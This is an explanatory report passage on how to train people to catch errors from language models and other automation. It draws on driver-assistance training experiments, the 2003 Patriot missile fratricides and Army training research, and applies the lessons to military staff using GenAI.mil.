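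The effect on source checking depends on how the citations change. If the new version stops inventing references but sometimes misstates what real reports say, the officer can no longer just confirm that the report exists. The officer also has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, which the physicians who used CORA often got wrong.

Independent estimates have a different weakness in that they miss small errors. If the new version double-counts one unit instead of eight, its wrong totals will probably fall within the officer's estimated range. Smaller errors usually do less damage, but after seeing several such totals, she may conclude that the new model adds correctly.

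A model update is most likely to harm routines that rely on the model's own answers, such as some users' habit of asking the same question again to see whether the answer changes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which models answered difficult questions 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. But that answer was correct on 48% of the questions, compared with 52% for the smaller model. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, it was wrong in 48% of cases.

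An officer who moved from the smaller model to the larger one would therefore see steadier answers and might take them for better ones. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Instructors can make up for some of the lost reminders with practice drafts that contain planted errors, but they should update the errors along with the model. A draft full of nonexistent references would prepare officers for the version they no longer use. A citation to a real report that doesn't quite support the claim, or a total that is off by one unit, would give them practice catching the errors a better model is more likely to leave.

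## Transfer to new tasks: driver-assistance and process-control experiments

Even if the Pentagon kept one model for years, the officer would change jobs. Suppose she moves from logistics to personnel and has to brief how many soldiers the force has. The same model condenses forty personnel reports into a table and a total, so the draft looks much like the fuel estimate. Her training will help to the extent that the two tasks are alike. If the model miscounts long columns of any kind, she can still use her cue to find the error. The cue won't help if the model made mistakes on fuel only because military units reported it in different measures.

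A learned response can also do harm when a new task looks the same but works differently, which psychologists call negative transfer. Suppose 150 soldiers are on loan, and both their home unit and their host unit list them. The forty rows add up to 4,200, but the model correctly removes the duplicates and gives a total of 4,050. The officer sees a long table, adds up the column as her course taught her, and replaces the right total with the wrong one. A habit of opening the reports is less likely to mislead her, since she might notice the same names on two lists.

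The closest comparison of the two kinds of training comes from driving.

### The car's limits or the driver's job

Many new cars have adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead, and lane keeping assist, which steers to keep the car in its lane. With both switched on, the car does the physical driving, but the driver still has to watch the road and take over when the systems can't handle a situation. Owner's manuals usually list the situations in which the systems may fail, and each entry works like an error cue.

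DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, compared a video about the limits of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) with one about the driver's responsibility. DeGuzman's doctoral thesis, *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2023), describes both videos in detail. Each lasted about eight minutes and began by explaining what the two systems do and what their sensors can detect. The limits video then went through 41 situations in which one system or the other may not work, with a picture for each.

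The responsibility video acted out only two of the limits. In the first scene, a driver is looking at a phone when a slower vehicle cuts in, too close for the cruise control to brake in time, and the cars collide. The scene then replays with the driver watching the road and braking. In the second, the car drifts out of its lane where the markings are missing. The video again shows this once with an inattentive driver and once with an attentive one. Viewers learned two limits, but the main lesson was to watch the road, a habit that applies in any situation.

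The analysis covered 61 people, about half of whom had used both systems before. They watched 16 dashcam clips and said what they would do in each if the systems were on. The driver would need to take over in eight of the clips, and the systems should handle the other eight. Participants went through the clips before the video, straight after it and again four to nine weeks later, without learning whether their answers were right.

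A driver who intervenes more often after training hasn't necessarily learned when to intervene. The researchers therefore calculated two scores. *Sensitivity* (d′) measures how well someone tells the two kinds of clip apart, and *bias* (c) measures a general leaning towards intervening or not:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of takeover clips in which the person would intervene, and F is the share of the other clips in which she would intervene needlessly. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes 0.67. A negative c means the person leans towards intervening.

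Suppose a driver intervenes in six of the eight takeover clips and two of the eight others. Her d′ is 1.35 and her c is 0. After a course, she intervenes in seven takeover clips and four of the others, so her d′ is 1.15 and her c is −0.58. She misses one fewer danger, but only because she has become readier to intervene in any clip. An instructor who counted only the dangers she caught would call the course a success, even though her d′ fell.

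In the experiment, people new to the systems became better at telling the clips apart, and they were still better at the follow-up. Experienced users didn't improve significantly. Neither the video that listed 41 limits nor the one that showed two acted scenes helped people recognise trouble more than the other did.

Both videos made people readier to intervene, and part of that shift lasted until the follow-up. Straight after training, the limits group was more suspicious than the responsibility group. It was more inclined to intervene in the clips and to answer on a questionnaire that the systems would fail. Weeks later, the two groups no longer differed significantly on either measure.

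DeGuzman suggests that the limits group had forgotten some of what first made it wary. This is plausible, but scores for knowledge of the limits didn't fall significantly over the same weeks, so anything the group forgot must have been outside the questionnaire.

The limits group also trusted the systems less in the clips that the systems should have handled. That difference is weaker evidence than it seems because it is averaged over all three rounds, including the one before anyone had seen a video, and the groups may have differed from the start.

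### Too many limits, or a green light

The interviews after the videos show that a list of failures can mislead people in opposite directions. Of the 16 newcomers who saw the limits video, seven (44%) became less interested in using the systems, compared with 13% in each of the other groups. The researchers tested separately for differences by video and by experience and found neither significant. But two of these newcomers said they wouldn't use the systems at all, and one explained that "there are just too many negative possibilities". A staff officer who reacted this way to a list of her model's faults would go back to reading all forty reports.

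Two other newcomers in the limits group drew the opposite conclusion. Now that they knew where the systems fail, they said they would feel more comfortable doing something else in situations where the systems should work. One called such a situation a "green light". Relying on a list of known errors in this way is dangerous because no list is complete. An officer who assumes a draft is safe because it has no known error cue will skip the checks that could catch errors nobody has catalogued yet.

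Some people who saw the responsibility video also planned to do more while driving, such as eating or making calls, because the systems would share the work. Across both groups, though, 31% of people planned to cut down on distractions and 15% planned to increase them.

A general impression of a system can also carry over to situations where that impression is wrong. DeGuzman describes an experiment by Singer and Jenness in which all drivers were told about a system's limits, but some were introduced to it as "AutonoDrive" in optimistic terms and others as "DriveAssist" in more realistic terms. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to expect the system to handle situations beyond its abilities, and spent more time with their hands off the wheel. The participants who applied a language model's good record in sociology to moral questions made a similar mistake. If a course introduces a model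 as "excellent at summaries", that description may shape an officer's expectations more than the list of exceptions that follows.

### Looking away in a simulator

DeGuzman ran a second experiment in a driving simulator because people may act differently at the wheel than they say they would when shown a dashcam clip. Of the forty participants, thirteen saw the limits video, thirteen saw the responsibility video, and fourteen had no training on the systems' limits or the driver's role. Participants believed they could earn a bonus by driving well and by searching for matching phrases on a screen beside the wheel. An eye tracker followed their gaze. If they looked away from the road for three seconds, a warning icon appeared, and after four seconds a beep sounded.

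Each person drove through eight events in which their car had to slow down. In four, another vehicle changed lanes in front of them. In the other four, a vehicle ahead braked, for example behind a slow tractor. Both videos had mentioned the lane changes but not the braking. Each event had early warning signs, such as a car closing in on a slow truck before pulling out.

In the 20 seconds before any warning sign appeared, the responsibility group made 65% fewer glances of three seconds or more at the phrase task than the limits group (95% confidence interval 4% to 87%) and 75% fewer than the untrained group (95% confidence interval 35% to 90%). The first estimate is very uncertain, and the second is less so.

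The results after that point bear more directly on transfer.

| Measure | Responsibility group's result | Did it depend on whether training covered the event? |
|---|---|---|
| Moment of taking over | Earlier than both other groups | No |
| Rate of glances of three seconds or more at the phrase task | 84% lower than with no training | No |
| Share of time looking at the warning signs | Higher than the limits group | No |
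| Average length of glances at the phrase task | Shorter than with no training | Yes, lane changes only |
| Share of time looking at the phrase task | Lower than with no training | Yes, lane changes only |
| Acting or preparing to act before the event began | 4.7 times the odds with no training | Yes, lane changes only |
| Smallest gap to the vehicle ahead | No effect of training | No |

Drivers took over earlier both in the kind of event the video had shown and in the kind it hadn't, so the habit of watching the road seems to have carried over to new events. But finer adjustments, such as moving a foot towards the brake before the other car signalled, improved only in the kind of event they had seen.

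The limits group did no better than the untrained group on any measure of looking or taking over, including in the lane changes its own video had covered. The lesson therefore didn't measurably help with the trained case, and it also failed to transfer.

One reason may be how the videos presented the material. The limits video showed lane changes as one still picture among many, while the responsibility video used a few acted scenes. DeGuzman notes that participants may have found the pictures less engaging. A limits video that acted out two failures might have done much better, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the videos' content from the effect of their presentation.

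The events not covered in the videos weren't completely new. Before the test, everyone did a practice drive in which a lead vehicle twice braked suddenly. The braking differed from that in the test events, but all three groups had just had a lesson in what the cruise control could and couldn't do. So the experiment is a weaker test of transfer to unfamiliar problems than the label "not covered" implies.

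The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. The thesis reports the overall effect of training on 21 measures of looking and driving. Four effects were significant, and about one would be expected by chance if training had no real effect on any measure. Training made no measurable difference to how close drivers came to the vehicle ahead or to whether they took over, which they did in 86% of the events. The 16 collisions were too few to analyse. The responsibility group paid better attention, but nobody has shown that it drove more safely.

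### Forty participants or forty-seven

The simulator study also appeared as a journal article, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024). The article's abstract gives 47 participants instead of the thesis's 40, without explaining the change. DeGuzman had prepared 16 orders of events for each of the three groups, so a complete set would have needed 48 people. Most likely the researchers tested more people after the thesis and ended one short of 48, but this is an inference from the design.

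One of the main results changed between the thesis and the article, which had more data. In the thesis, the responsibility group took over earlier than both other groups. In the article, the responsibility group and the untrained group both took over earlier than the limits group. The responsibility video therefore no longer had a clear advantage over no training on this measure, and the limits video appeared to make drivers slower to take over than no training did.

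This result is worse for teaching limits than the one in the thesis. Drivers who have a list in mind may wait to see whether the situation matches it, though neither version tested this. The result is also worse for transfer, because earlier takeovers were the best evidence that the responsibility video helped with events it hadn't covered.

The two accounts also differ on the warning signs. The thesis reports more time spent looking at them regardless of the kind of event, but the article lists this among the extra benefits for events covered in training. The most dependable finding in the two accounts is the advantage in long glances, which held against both other groups and doesn't depend on which event follows, because it concerns the period before any warning sign.

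### Limits that drivers never meet

People also have to remember a cue until they need it. DeGuzman cites research by Beggiato and colleagues in which drivers forgot the cruise-control limits they never experienced. The online study suggests that experience would seldom refresh the lesson. At the follow-up, 25 participants had used the systems since training, but only three reported running into a limit, and those three had refreshed only one or two of the 41 entries.

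Limits may be more common than this suggests. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025), a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, cites road tests of five such systems. The cars left their lane, failed to slow down or made a similar error about once every eight miles. The test routes may have been harder than ordinary roads, but some of the 22 people who reported no limit had probably met one and corrected the steering without thinking of it as a failure.

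DeGuzman's survey of North American drivers fits this explanation. Owners of cars with cruise control and lane keeping systems were hardly better than other drivers at telling what the systems could and couldn't do. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, owners scored 0.62 for cruise control and non-owners 0.59, while both groups scored 0.64 for lane keeping. But owners were more likely to say that a system could handle a situation.

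An officer hears late, if at all, that an estimate was wrong, so she is even less likely to learn from using the AI. If her course taught her ten error cues, she will probably remember only those for errors she has caught in her own work. Short refreshers with a few old drafts could replace the missing experience, and they would matter most for rare faults with serious consequences.

A verification habit has an advantage here because people can practise it on every draft, whether or not the draft is wrong, though they may not. DeGuzman measured where drivers looked, but only on the day of training, and the follow-up weeks later recorded only what people said they would do. Neither study shows that the habit of watching the road lasted.

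### Where knowing the limits helps

Other driving studies give more support for teaching drivers a system's limits. DeGuzman describes a simulator experiment in which drivers who knew that cruise control doesn't react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they met one. In another, people trained from an owner's manual took over fastest in several events, followed by people with six months' experience and then people with neither. These results are consistent with the idea that a cue helps people handle the specific case it describes.

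In a test-track study by Victor and colleagues, participants received classroom training on the limits of a car that controlled its own speed and steering, and reminders in the car to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Even so, 30% of them hit an inflatable car in their path. Many said afterwards that they had expected the system to handle it.

These drivers had received a version of both lessons, but for some of them neither was enough. Looking at the obstacle didn't help drivers who believed the car would brake, much as reading a citation didn't help physicians who still accepted a wrong answer. A checking habit needs a rule for acting on the result, such as braking unless the car has already slowed, or holding back a figure until someone has explained the gap.

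A possible middle way is to teach people how the system works so that they can predict its failures themselves. In principle, this should transfer best. A driver who knows that the sensor points straight ahead and has a limited range could work out that it will lose a vehicle on a bend, even if no list of failures mentions bends. Boelhouwer and colleagues explained how the sensors work and how far they reach to people who had never used such systems. DeGuzman reports that these people were no better at deciding when to take over than people who had learned nothing about the system. Boelhouwer's team thought the explanation was too hard to remember and apply while the traffic was changing.

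Control-room operators face the same choice. They can learn a response to each known fault, which is quick but doesn't help with new ones, or they can learn how the plant works and reason from that, which takes longer when an alarm is sounding. The process-control experiment with the failing diagnostic aid doesn't settle this choice, because it didn't show whether trainees would check a different aid or cope with a different kind of fault.

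A staff officer usually has more time than a driver on a bend or an operator responding to an alarm. If she knows that a language model reads a long file in pieces, she has minutes to ask which of her forty reports it might have skipped. Boelhouwer's lesson may therefore have failed more because of time pressure than because such knowledge has little value. But she would still need to know how her own tool handles files, and most users have no way to find out.

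### Adding the driver to the lesson

The AAA Foundation's report tested whether teaching people about the driver's role adds anything to teaching them about the system. In the first of two experiments, Zhang and colleagues divided 60 people into three groups, all of which learned what driver-assistance systems do, how to switch them on and off and where they may fail. One group learned only this, a second also answered questions and got feedback, and a third also learned about the driver's role, such as avoiding distraction, keeping track of the traffic and not expecting the technology to do what it can't. Everyone then drove in a simulator and met situations that the systems weren't designed to handle reliably.

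Every kind of training improved people's knowledge, and feedback improved it most. But none significantly improved their decisions about switching the systems off where the systems wouldn't work. Some groups reacted faster or steered better in certain comparisons, but there was no consistent pattern.

The experiments differed in what they taught and measured, which may explain why this result seems to contradict DeGuzman's. Zhang and colleagues added material on responsibility to a lesson on limits, while DeGuzman replaced most of such a lesson with it. Zhang and colleagues also measured whether drivers switched the systems off. The nearest equivalent in DeGuzman's study was whether drivers took over at all, and training had no effect on that either. DeGuzman's training did improve where people looked, but the published summary of the AAA experiments reports no measure of that. With about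 20 people in each group, the first AAA experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

A study by Zheng and colleagues, which DeGuzman describes, gives another reason to combine the two lessons. People used cruise control more in a simulator when their training covered the driver's role and responsibility as well as the system's limits than when it covered limits alone. That would help with the underreliance seen among newcomers who found the list discouraging. But more use is an improvement only if people use the system in the right places, which the percentage of time it was on doesn't measure.

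In the second AAA experiment, another 60 people learned from videos or in a real car, by either watching a demonstration or practising. Those who learned in the car gained more knowledge. Training in the car may also have led to better decisions in situations most like the training, and video to better decisions across a wider range, but Zhang and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive. If it held up, it would suggest that realistic practice produces strong but narrow learning. An officer who practises only on fuel estimates, in the tool she uses at work, might become very good at checking fuel estimates. It would then be worth giving up some realism so that she could also spend a few hours practising on personnel counts and intelligence summaries.

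### Watching a road and checking a document

Looking up at the road, like reading a cockpit gauge, is much easier than checking a document, and drivers have years of practice at it. The simulator experiment can't show that a similar video would get officers to carry out source checks, which are longer and duller.

The officer also gives up more than the driver does by paying attention. A driver with the systems on has little else that she needs to do, and the phrase task in the simulator was there to tempt people. The officer has the rest of her job to do, and that work waits while she reads a report. An appeal to responsibility may therefore push her both to open the report and to get on with her other work.

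Telling people "you are responsible" does not in itself teach them a verification habit. The responsibility video showed exactly what the attentive driver did and when. A version for staff officers would need to be as concrete. It could show an officer briefing that there are six days of fuel and the vehicles stopping on the fifth day, then replay the scene with her opening five reports before she reads the draft. Telling officers to take ownership of AI output without showing them what to do would be closer to the "Verify" label, which made no difference in the cockpit experiments.

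The people in these studies were ordinary drivers, and the simulator groups were small enough for seven more participants to change a main result. A military school could test transfer more directly by training two classes on fuel estimates, one in the model's error cues and one in checking habits, then giving both the personnel draft with the soldiers on loan. The class trained on the cues should be quicker if the total is wrong. Giving both classes the draft in which the model correctly removed the duplicates would show how many officers in each change a right answer to a wrong one.

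## Military experience: Patriot crews and today's language-model training

Long before it had language models, the US Army had to decide what to teach soldiers who used a system that could make mistakes. Its Patriot air defence system detects an object by radar, classifies it, and either recommends an attack or carries one out automatically. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Army researchers spent years working out why, and their reports address both kinds of training, covering what crews knew about the system's errors and whether they could check its answers.

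### Two aircraft in eleven engagements

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the war, nine of which were ballistic missiles. One of the other two was a British Tornado, which the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed the crew to fire on such a missile in self-defence. According to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide.

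The second aircraft was a US Navy F-18. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired, so units kept their launchers on standby. In Hawley's account (*Patriot Wars*, 2017), electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, but there was none, and it found the F-18 instead.

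Hawley's 2007 report says simply that Patriot misclassified the F-18 as a ballistic missile. According to the later account, the track didn't come from an aircraft at all, and this difference matters for training. Knowing that Patriot could misclassify an aircraft as a missile would have helped a crew with the Tornado. On that later account, the crew in the F-18 case would have needed to know instead that interference can create tracks of things that don't exist. The tactical director also needed to know, or remember, what his order would do in automatic mode.

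Only one of the 11 engagements was against a supposed anti-radiation missile, and that target was the Tornado. Of the ten against supposed ballistic missiles, nine were correct. Treating the label "anti-radiation missile" as a warning sign would have flagged one of the two errors and none of the nine correct engagements. One case is far too few to show that the label predicts errors, but the Army also had its own test results.

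### What the Army knew before the war

According to Hawley, operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Software upgrades didn't fully fix the problem, and neither crew training nor unit procedures covered it. Crews continued to believe that the system wouldn't confuse aircraft with missiles.

It is less clear how specific the warnings were. Hawley gives no error rates for the tests and doesn't say whether Patriot labelled an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile in any of them. The boards of inquiry covered the incidents in more detail, but their reports are classified. Hawley also allows that some users may have heard about the problem and done little in response.

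There were other warnings. Anecdotal reports from the 1991 Gulf War described near misses with friendly aircraft when Patriot was in automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on the risks of automated air defence, and he recalls that a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him it had "predicted everything that happened". But he claims only that researchers can foresee the kinds of errors people will make, not when or how often.

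Once trainers know what kind of error a system makes, they can start teaching crews a cue for spotting it. The Army knew about Patriot's classification problems but assumed that operators would make up for them. Nobody told crews about the errors or tested whether they could catch them, and the prevailing culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

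The Army's board of inquiry also criticised the training for its "rote drills". A crew could pass by carrying out each step correctly, without having to judge whether the system was right. The case can't show whether error cues or verification habits work better, because these crews had little of either. It does show that an organisation can know about a failure pattern for years without telling the people who need to know.

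### What a crew can check in ten seconds

Hawley doesn't list the other information that the crew facing the Tornado could have used, but later descriptions of the job suggest some possibilities. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, describe a tactical control officer who talks to battalion headquarters and other batteries and keeps the system's airspace orders up to date. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, report that crews also interpret how an object is moving. The crews' identification process has enough redundancy that no soldier has to identify a track alone, but identification becomes harder if the crew loses its main communications link.

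These crews served more than a decade after the invasion, so the crew in 2003 may not have had all the same information. Even if it did, nobody can read through airspace orders in ten seconds. A crew might have time to check the object's speed and height, or perhaps ask one question over the radio.

Most of the checking would have had to happen earlier. Suppose a crew began its shift by independently estimating which friendly aircraft would return through its sector, and roughly when. If a supposed missile then appeared where and when one of those aircraft was expected, the crew would have a reason to doubt the label before the ten seconds began.

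An error cue suits such a short decision better because recalling it takes almost no time. But a cue only gives the crew a reason to doubt the label, and holding fire against a real anti-radiation missile could get them killed. The crew would need a rule, agreed in advance, for what to do when a cue applies and they have no time to check. A staff officer rarely faces this problem because she can usually brief a doubtful figure as unconfirmed.

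In the F-18 case, the Army's board concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence to call off the engagement after the launch, and it recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crew had done what its training and commanders encouraged. The board knew the target was an F-18, which made it easy to pick out the evidence that mattered. But if the board was right, the director had evidence to check, and the failure was partly due to poor checking habits.

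The standby order was meant to create time for a check, but ending the pause was also the command to fire. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the end of the wait didn't commit anyone to the AI's suggestion. If a staff requires a second look at a draft, opening the draft for review should not also send it to the commander.

### Recommendations for deeper expertise

In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the incidents. He was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". The main recommendations from Hawley's team were to redesign the operators' role so that soldiers really made the decision to fire, and to reconsider how much expertise the job required.

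In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) said crews should learn adaptive skill, the ability to recognise an unusual situation and work out what to do. They also recommended teaching the system's errors. They said testers should push the system until it fails and find out why. The Army should then tell commanders and operators about the failure patterns and train them in situations where they occur.

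The goal was for operators to trust the system in some situations and question it in others, which is close to calibrated reliance. Hawley and colleagues cited research showing that people can manage imperfect automation if someone warns them about the nature and source of its faults. But they thought even well-prepared operators might not manage to adjust their trust this way, and they called for experiments.

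Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, also warn against teaching only the failures that have already happened. They treat the two shootdowns as examples of a wider class of surprises. If instructors simply add the shootdowns to the syllabus, these unusual events become one more routine. Trainees also start to recognise a practice scenario after about three uses, and then game the exercise instead of learning from it. A staff that reuses its draft with the eight double-counted units would probably have the same problem.

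Hawley and Mares propose two stages of training. Crews would first practise ordinary air battles until they know the basics, then work through increasingly novel and difficult scenarios while an instructor explains why each decision was good or bad. Crews should practise together, because members have to notice when one of them is overloaded or mistaken.

Adaptive skill is broader than a verification habit. An officer with the habit opens the sources every time, but she needs adaptive skill to notice when the usual sources won't settle the question, for example because all the unit reports share an error. Source checking can become a rote drill too if she doesn't ask what would prove the draft wrong.

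This kind of expertise takes a long time to develop. Hawley and colleagues compared the minimum preparation of US Patriot operators with that of people in two similar jobs.

| Job | Time from starting training to qualifying |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for aircraft en route | 28 to 40 months |

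The table gives only time spent, so it can't show that Israeli crews identify aircraft better. The Israeli figure also includes service in the unit between courses. Hawley and colleagues don't claim that either comparison gives the right length of training, but they cite a rule of thumb that becoming even an entry-level expert in a complex job takes 5,000 hours of practice, or about 29 months at 40 hours a week. The rule comes from general research on expertise, and nobody had tested it on Patriot crews.

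What the training covers also matters. One battalion required soldiers to earn the entry-level crew certification within 180 days of arriving. People in the units told the researchers that this certificate was really a "learners permit". It showed that a crew could handle a battle in which things were what they appeared to be, which wasn't true of either friendly aircraft.

### An upgrade that outran the training

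The Army's first large attempt to fix the problems was a software upgrade called Post-Deployment Build 6, or PDB-6. It addressed many of the faults that people blamed for the shootdowns. Hawley's team watched one unit train with it for a formal test from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006.

Hawley and Mares report that the unit completed its training events but didn't meet its performance objectives. According to Hawley, the training focused too little on fighting the air battle, set inadequate standards and gave crews poor feedback. During the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The system lost tracks or matched them wrongly, and units lost their network connections, much as they had in 2003.

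The Army's evaluators concluded that the upgrade required more of operators than the current training standard prepared them for. Hawley says the request to release the software still mostly ignored these human problems.

The PDB-6 upgrade was a kind of model update, and the old failure patterns seem to have persisted after it. A crew that had learned cues from 2003 would still have found some of them useful. Cues don't always remain as useful after a language-model update, as the estimate for Gemma showed. Hawley gives no error rates for Patriot before and after the upgrade, so PDB-6 may have fixed many errors and still left enough to cause trouble.

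The test also can't separate the effects of the software from those of the training, because the Army was trying out a new command post at the same time, and crews had new software, new roles and too little preparation. Hawley similarly argues that it is impossible to judge a new system fairly with a badly trained crew. A staff would have the same difficulty if it tested a new language model with officers who had barely used it.

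Hawley reports that by 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its exercises and was teaching crews how to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications. The first change teaches failure patterns, and the second teaches a checking habit. The query is only a partly independent check because the answer comes from the system that made the classification. A query would help most if it showed the crew the underlying radar data.

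Similar incidents still happened in tests of later upgrades, particularly when a test departed from the script and crews met situations they hadn't trained for. Hawley and Mares had warned about this. But Hawley doesn't say how many incidents there were, so they may have become less common. He also says the Army hadn't substantially lengthened the training, so it never fully tried what his team had recommended.

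### A trainer for judgement

The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer was a more direct attempt to teach reasoning. Graves and colleagues began by interviewing 25 trainers and leaders at the Army's air defence school and 30 from operational units. They found that most training still emphasised technical knowledge of the system over problem solving. Some soldiers who trained others had little preparation for it. In one crew, a private regularly filled a post that normally goes to a sergeant.

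The researchers then asked experts which events in an air battle force a crew to make a decision, and built computer lessons around those events. The lessons were set in an invented mission to defend friendly forces in the southeastern United States. Trainees looked at radar pictures and information about the mission, decided what to do and received feedback. The researchers wanted to give new crew members some of the judgement that experts usually develop over a career.

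The trainer taught general reasoning about air defence and left out Patriot's quirks. Its designers wanted an unclassified product, so they avoided simulating the system's real capabilities and focused on decisions instead of technical operations. A soldier could become better at weighing conflicting information without learning which objects Patriot tends to mistake for others.

Graves and colleagues tried it with soldiers of an air defence brigade in North Carolina, who rated their own understanding and skills before and after training. The ratings rose in all 11 areas, and the gain was statistically significant in six. Chance alone would usually produce at most one significant result in 11 comparisons, so the soldiers clearly felt they had improved. But people often feel that way just after a course, and the ratings can't show whether these soldiers would have recognised the Tornado.

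The same researchers also watched two certification exercises for battalions about to deploy, and these came closer to combining both kinds of training. Crews fought three or four simulated air battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes, and reviewed their performance after each. The scenarios used the threats and rules of the coming mission, and some included failing equipment or communications. The people running the simulation could add a surprise at short notice, sometimes in response to what crews said over the radio, which makes the scenario much harder to memorise.

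### What crews think is the problem

Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 Patriot soldiers, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with eight points for the most harmful and one for the least. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked first, with an average of 6.9 points. Automation bias ranked second to last, with an average of 3.0.

Many of the soldiers ranked automation bias low because their training had stressed its consequences so heavily that they thought crews would no longer just accept the system's recommendation to fire. They may be right, but their belief is weak evidence, since Skitka's students also knew that their aid made mistakes and followed it anyway. The warrant officers, the technical specialists among Patriot officers, worried more about automation bias than the others did, though the groups were too small for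 a reliable comparison.

The interviews also suggest that the two problems are related. A soldier who doesn't understand how a maintenance fault affects the radar may have no reason to question what the radar shows. Drzymala and colleagues therefore recommend teaching operators why the system behaves as it does and what its limits are, instead of adding more procedures.

Boelhouwer's team tried this middle way with drivers. It didn't help the drivers, but it could have helped the tactical director, who needed to know that readying the launchers would make them fire. Patriot soldiers also train for months rather than minutes, and many told the researchers they had learned the system mostly by studying it on their own during deployments.

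### Software, training or organisation

All this assumes that better training could have prevented the shootdowns. In a 2024 article, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding instead emphasizes how the military acquired the software. If he is right, training is mostly a way for crews to make up for decisions that others made years earlier.

Much in Hawley's own account supports this explanation. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where an object was much less likely to be a friendly aircraft. In automatic mode, Patriot's operators had few chances to influence an engagement. Hawley also criticises the military for fixing requirements at the start of development and doing most of its evaluation near the end, when changes are difficult. Testers often dismissed problems with human performance as training issues to fix later,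 and most never got fixed.

The two explanations are compatible. The acquisition process explains why the misclassification fault was still in the software in 2003, and the training explains why crews didn't expect it. In both cases, people who could have acted on test results didn't receive them. But the acquisition explanation implies a limit to what training can achieve. No course could have given the crew facing the Tornado more than ten seconds, but a different design might have let them see more of the evidence in that time.

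In 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, compared Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's ship-based air defence system, and traced the difference to the two services' approaches to automation. The Army had encouraged crews to rely on it, while the Navy kept its crews more closely involved in decisions.

In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a US Navy cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner. Hawley and Mares report that more than ten years of research afterwards led the Navy to much the same conclusions they reached about Patriot: good decisions depend on deep expertise, and training should develop adaptive skill and teamwork. The new command post that the Army tested with PDB-6 also borrowed from the combat information centre on Aegis ships.

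The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the two services also organised their crews and command posts differently. One complaint that led to the new Patriot command post was that "two people inside a van" could no longer run an air battle. The comparison does suggest, though, that crews' reliance on automation depends on what their service rewards as well as what its courses teach. A logistics officer who has learned to check sources will soon stop if her commander praises only the fastest estimates.

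### What language-model users are taught

When the Department of War launched GenAI.mil, it announced free training for all its employees. The sessions were meant to build confidence in using AI, but the announcement included no syllabus, so it's impossible to tell whether they also teach people when to doubt an answer. The training offer, the portal's own reminder and officials' remarks in the press can still be sorted by the kind of lesson they contain.

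| What users receive | Kind of lesson |
|---|---|
| Free sessions meant to build confidence in using AI | Instruction in use |
| A reminder to double-check everything | Advice to verify, without a routine |
| A remark that Gemini suits searching and ChatGPT suits text | Informal knowledge about particular models |
| A suggestion to get a second and third opinion from other models | A general check, but weak against errors that models share |

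None of this teaches an officer which tasks her model gets wrong or gives her a checking routine.

Building confidence is a reasonable aim if staff are ignoring a useful tool. But Patriot crews before 2003 already had confidence in their system, and the first requirement Hawley lists for using automation prudently is accepting that it can fail. A course that shows a model's successes alongside its failures could build confidence and also teach staff that the model can fail.

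The Army's experience also suggests measuring training by performance rather than attendance. The unit that tested PDB-6 completed its training events and still performed poorly. A certificate in using GenAI.mil might likewise show only that an officer attended the session. Testing her on one faulty draft and one sound one would show more about what she had learned.

The portal's users also need someone to tell them what testers find, since the Army's test results never reached Patriot crews' training before 2003. Each service could assign one office to send out warnings about the current model and withdraw them when the model changes.

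A staff officer usually has minutes or hours to check a draft, so the Patriot crew's ten-second decision in 2003 is weak evidence about whether she can do it.

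## Training time, decision speed and how to divide the hours

Even when a staff officer has an hour to check a draft, she has to take that hour from other work. A verification habit takes minutes every time she uses it, while error cues have to be relearned after model updates. A fair comparison counts both training and checking time, because classroom hours alone would understate the time habits take, and minutes per draft would leave out the time spent learning and relearning cues.

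### When a check is worth the time

For a single output, the officer can weigh the time a check takes against the harm it is likely to prevent. She should check if

chance of error × share of errors a check catches × cost of an uncaught error > checking time

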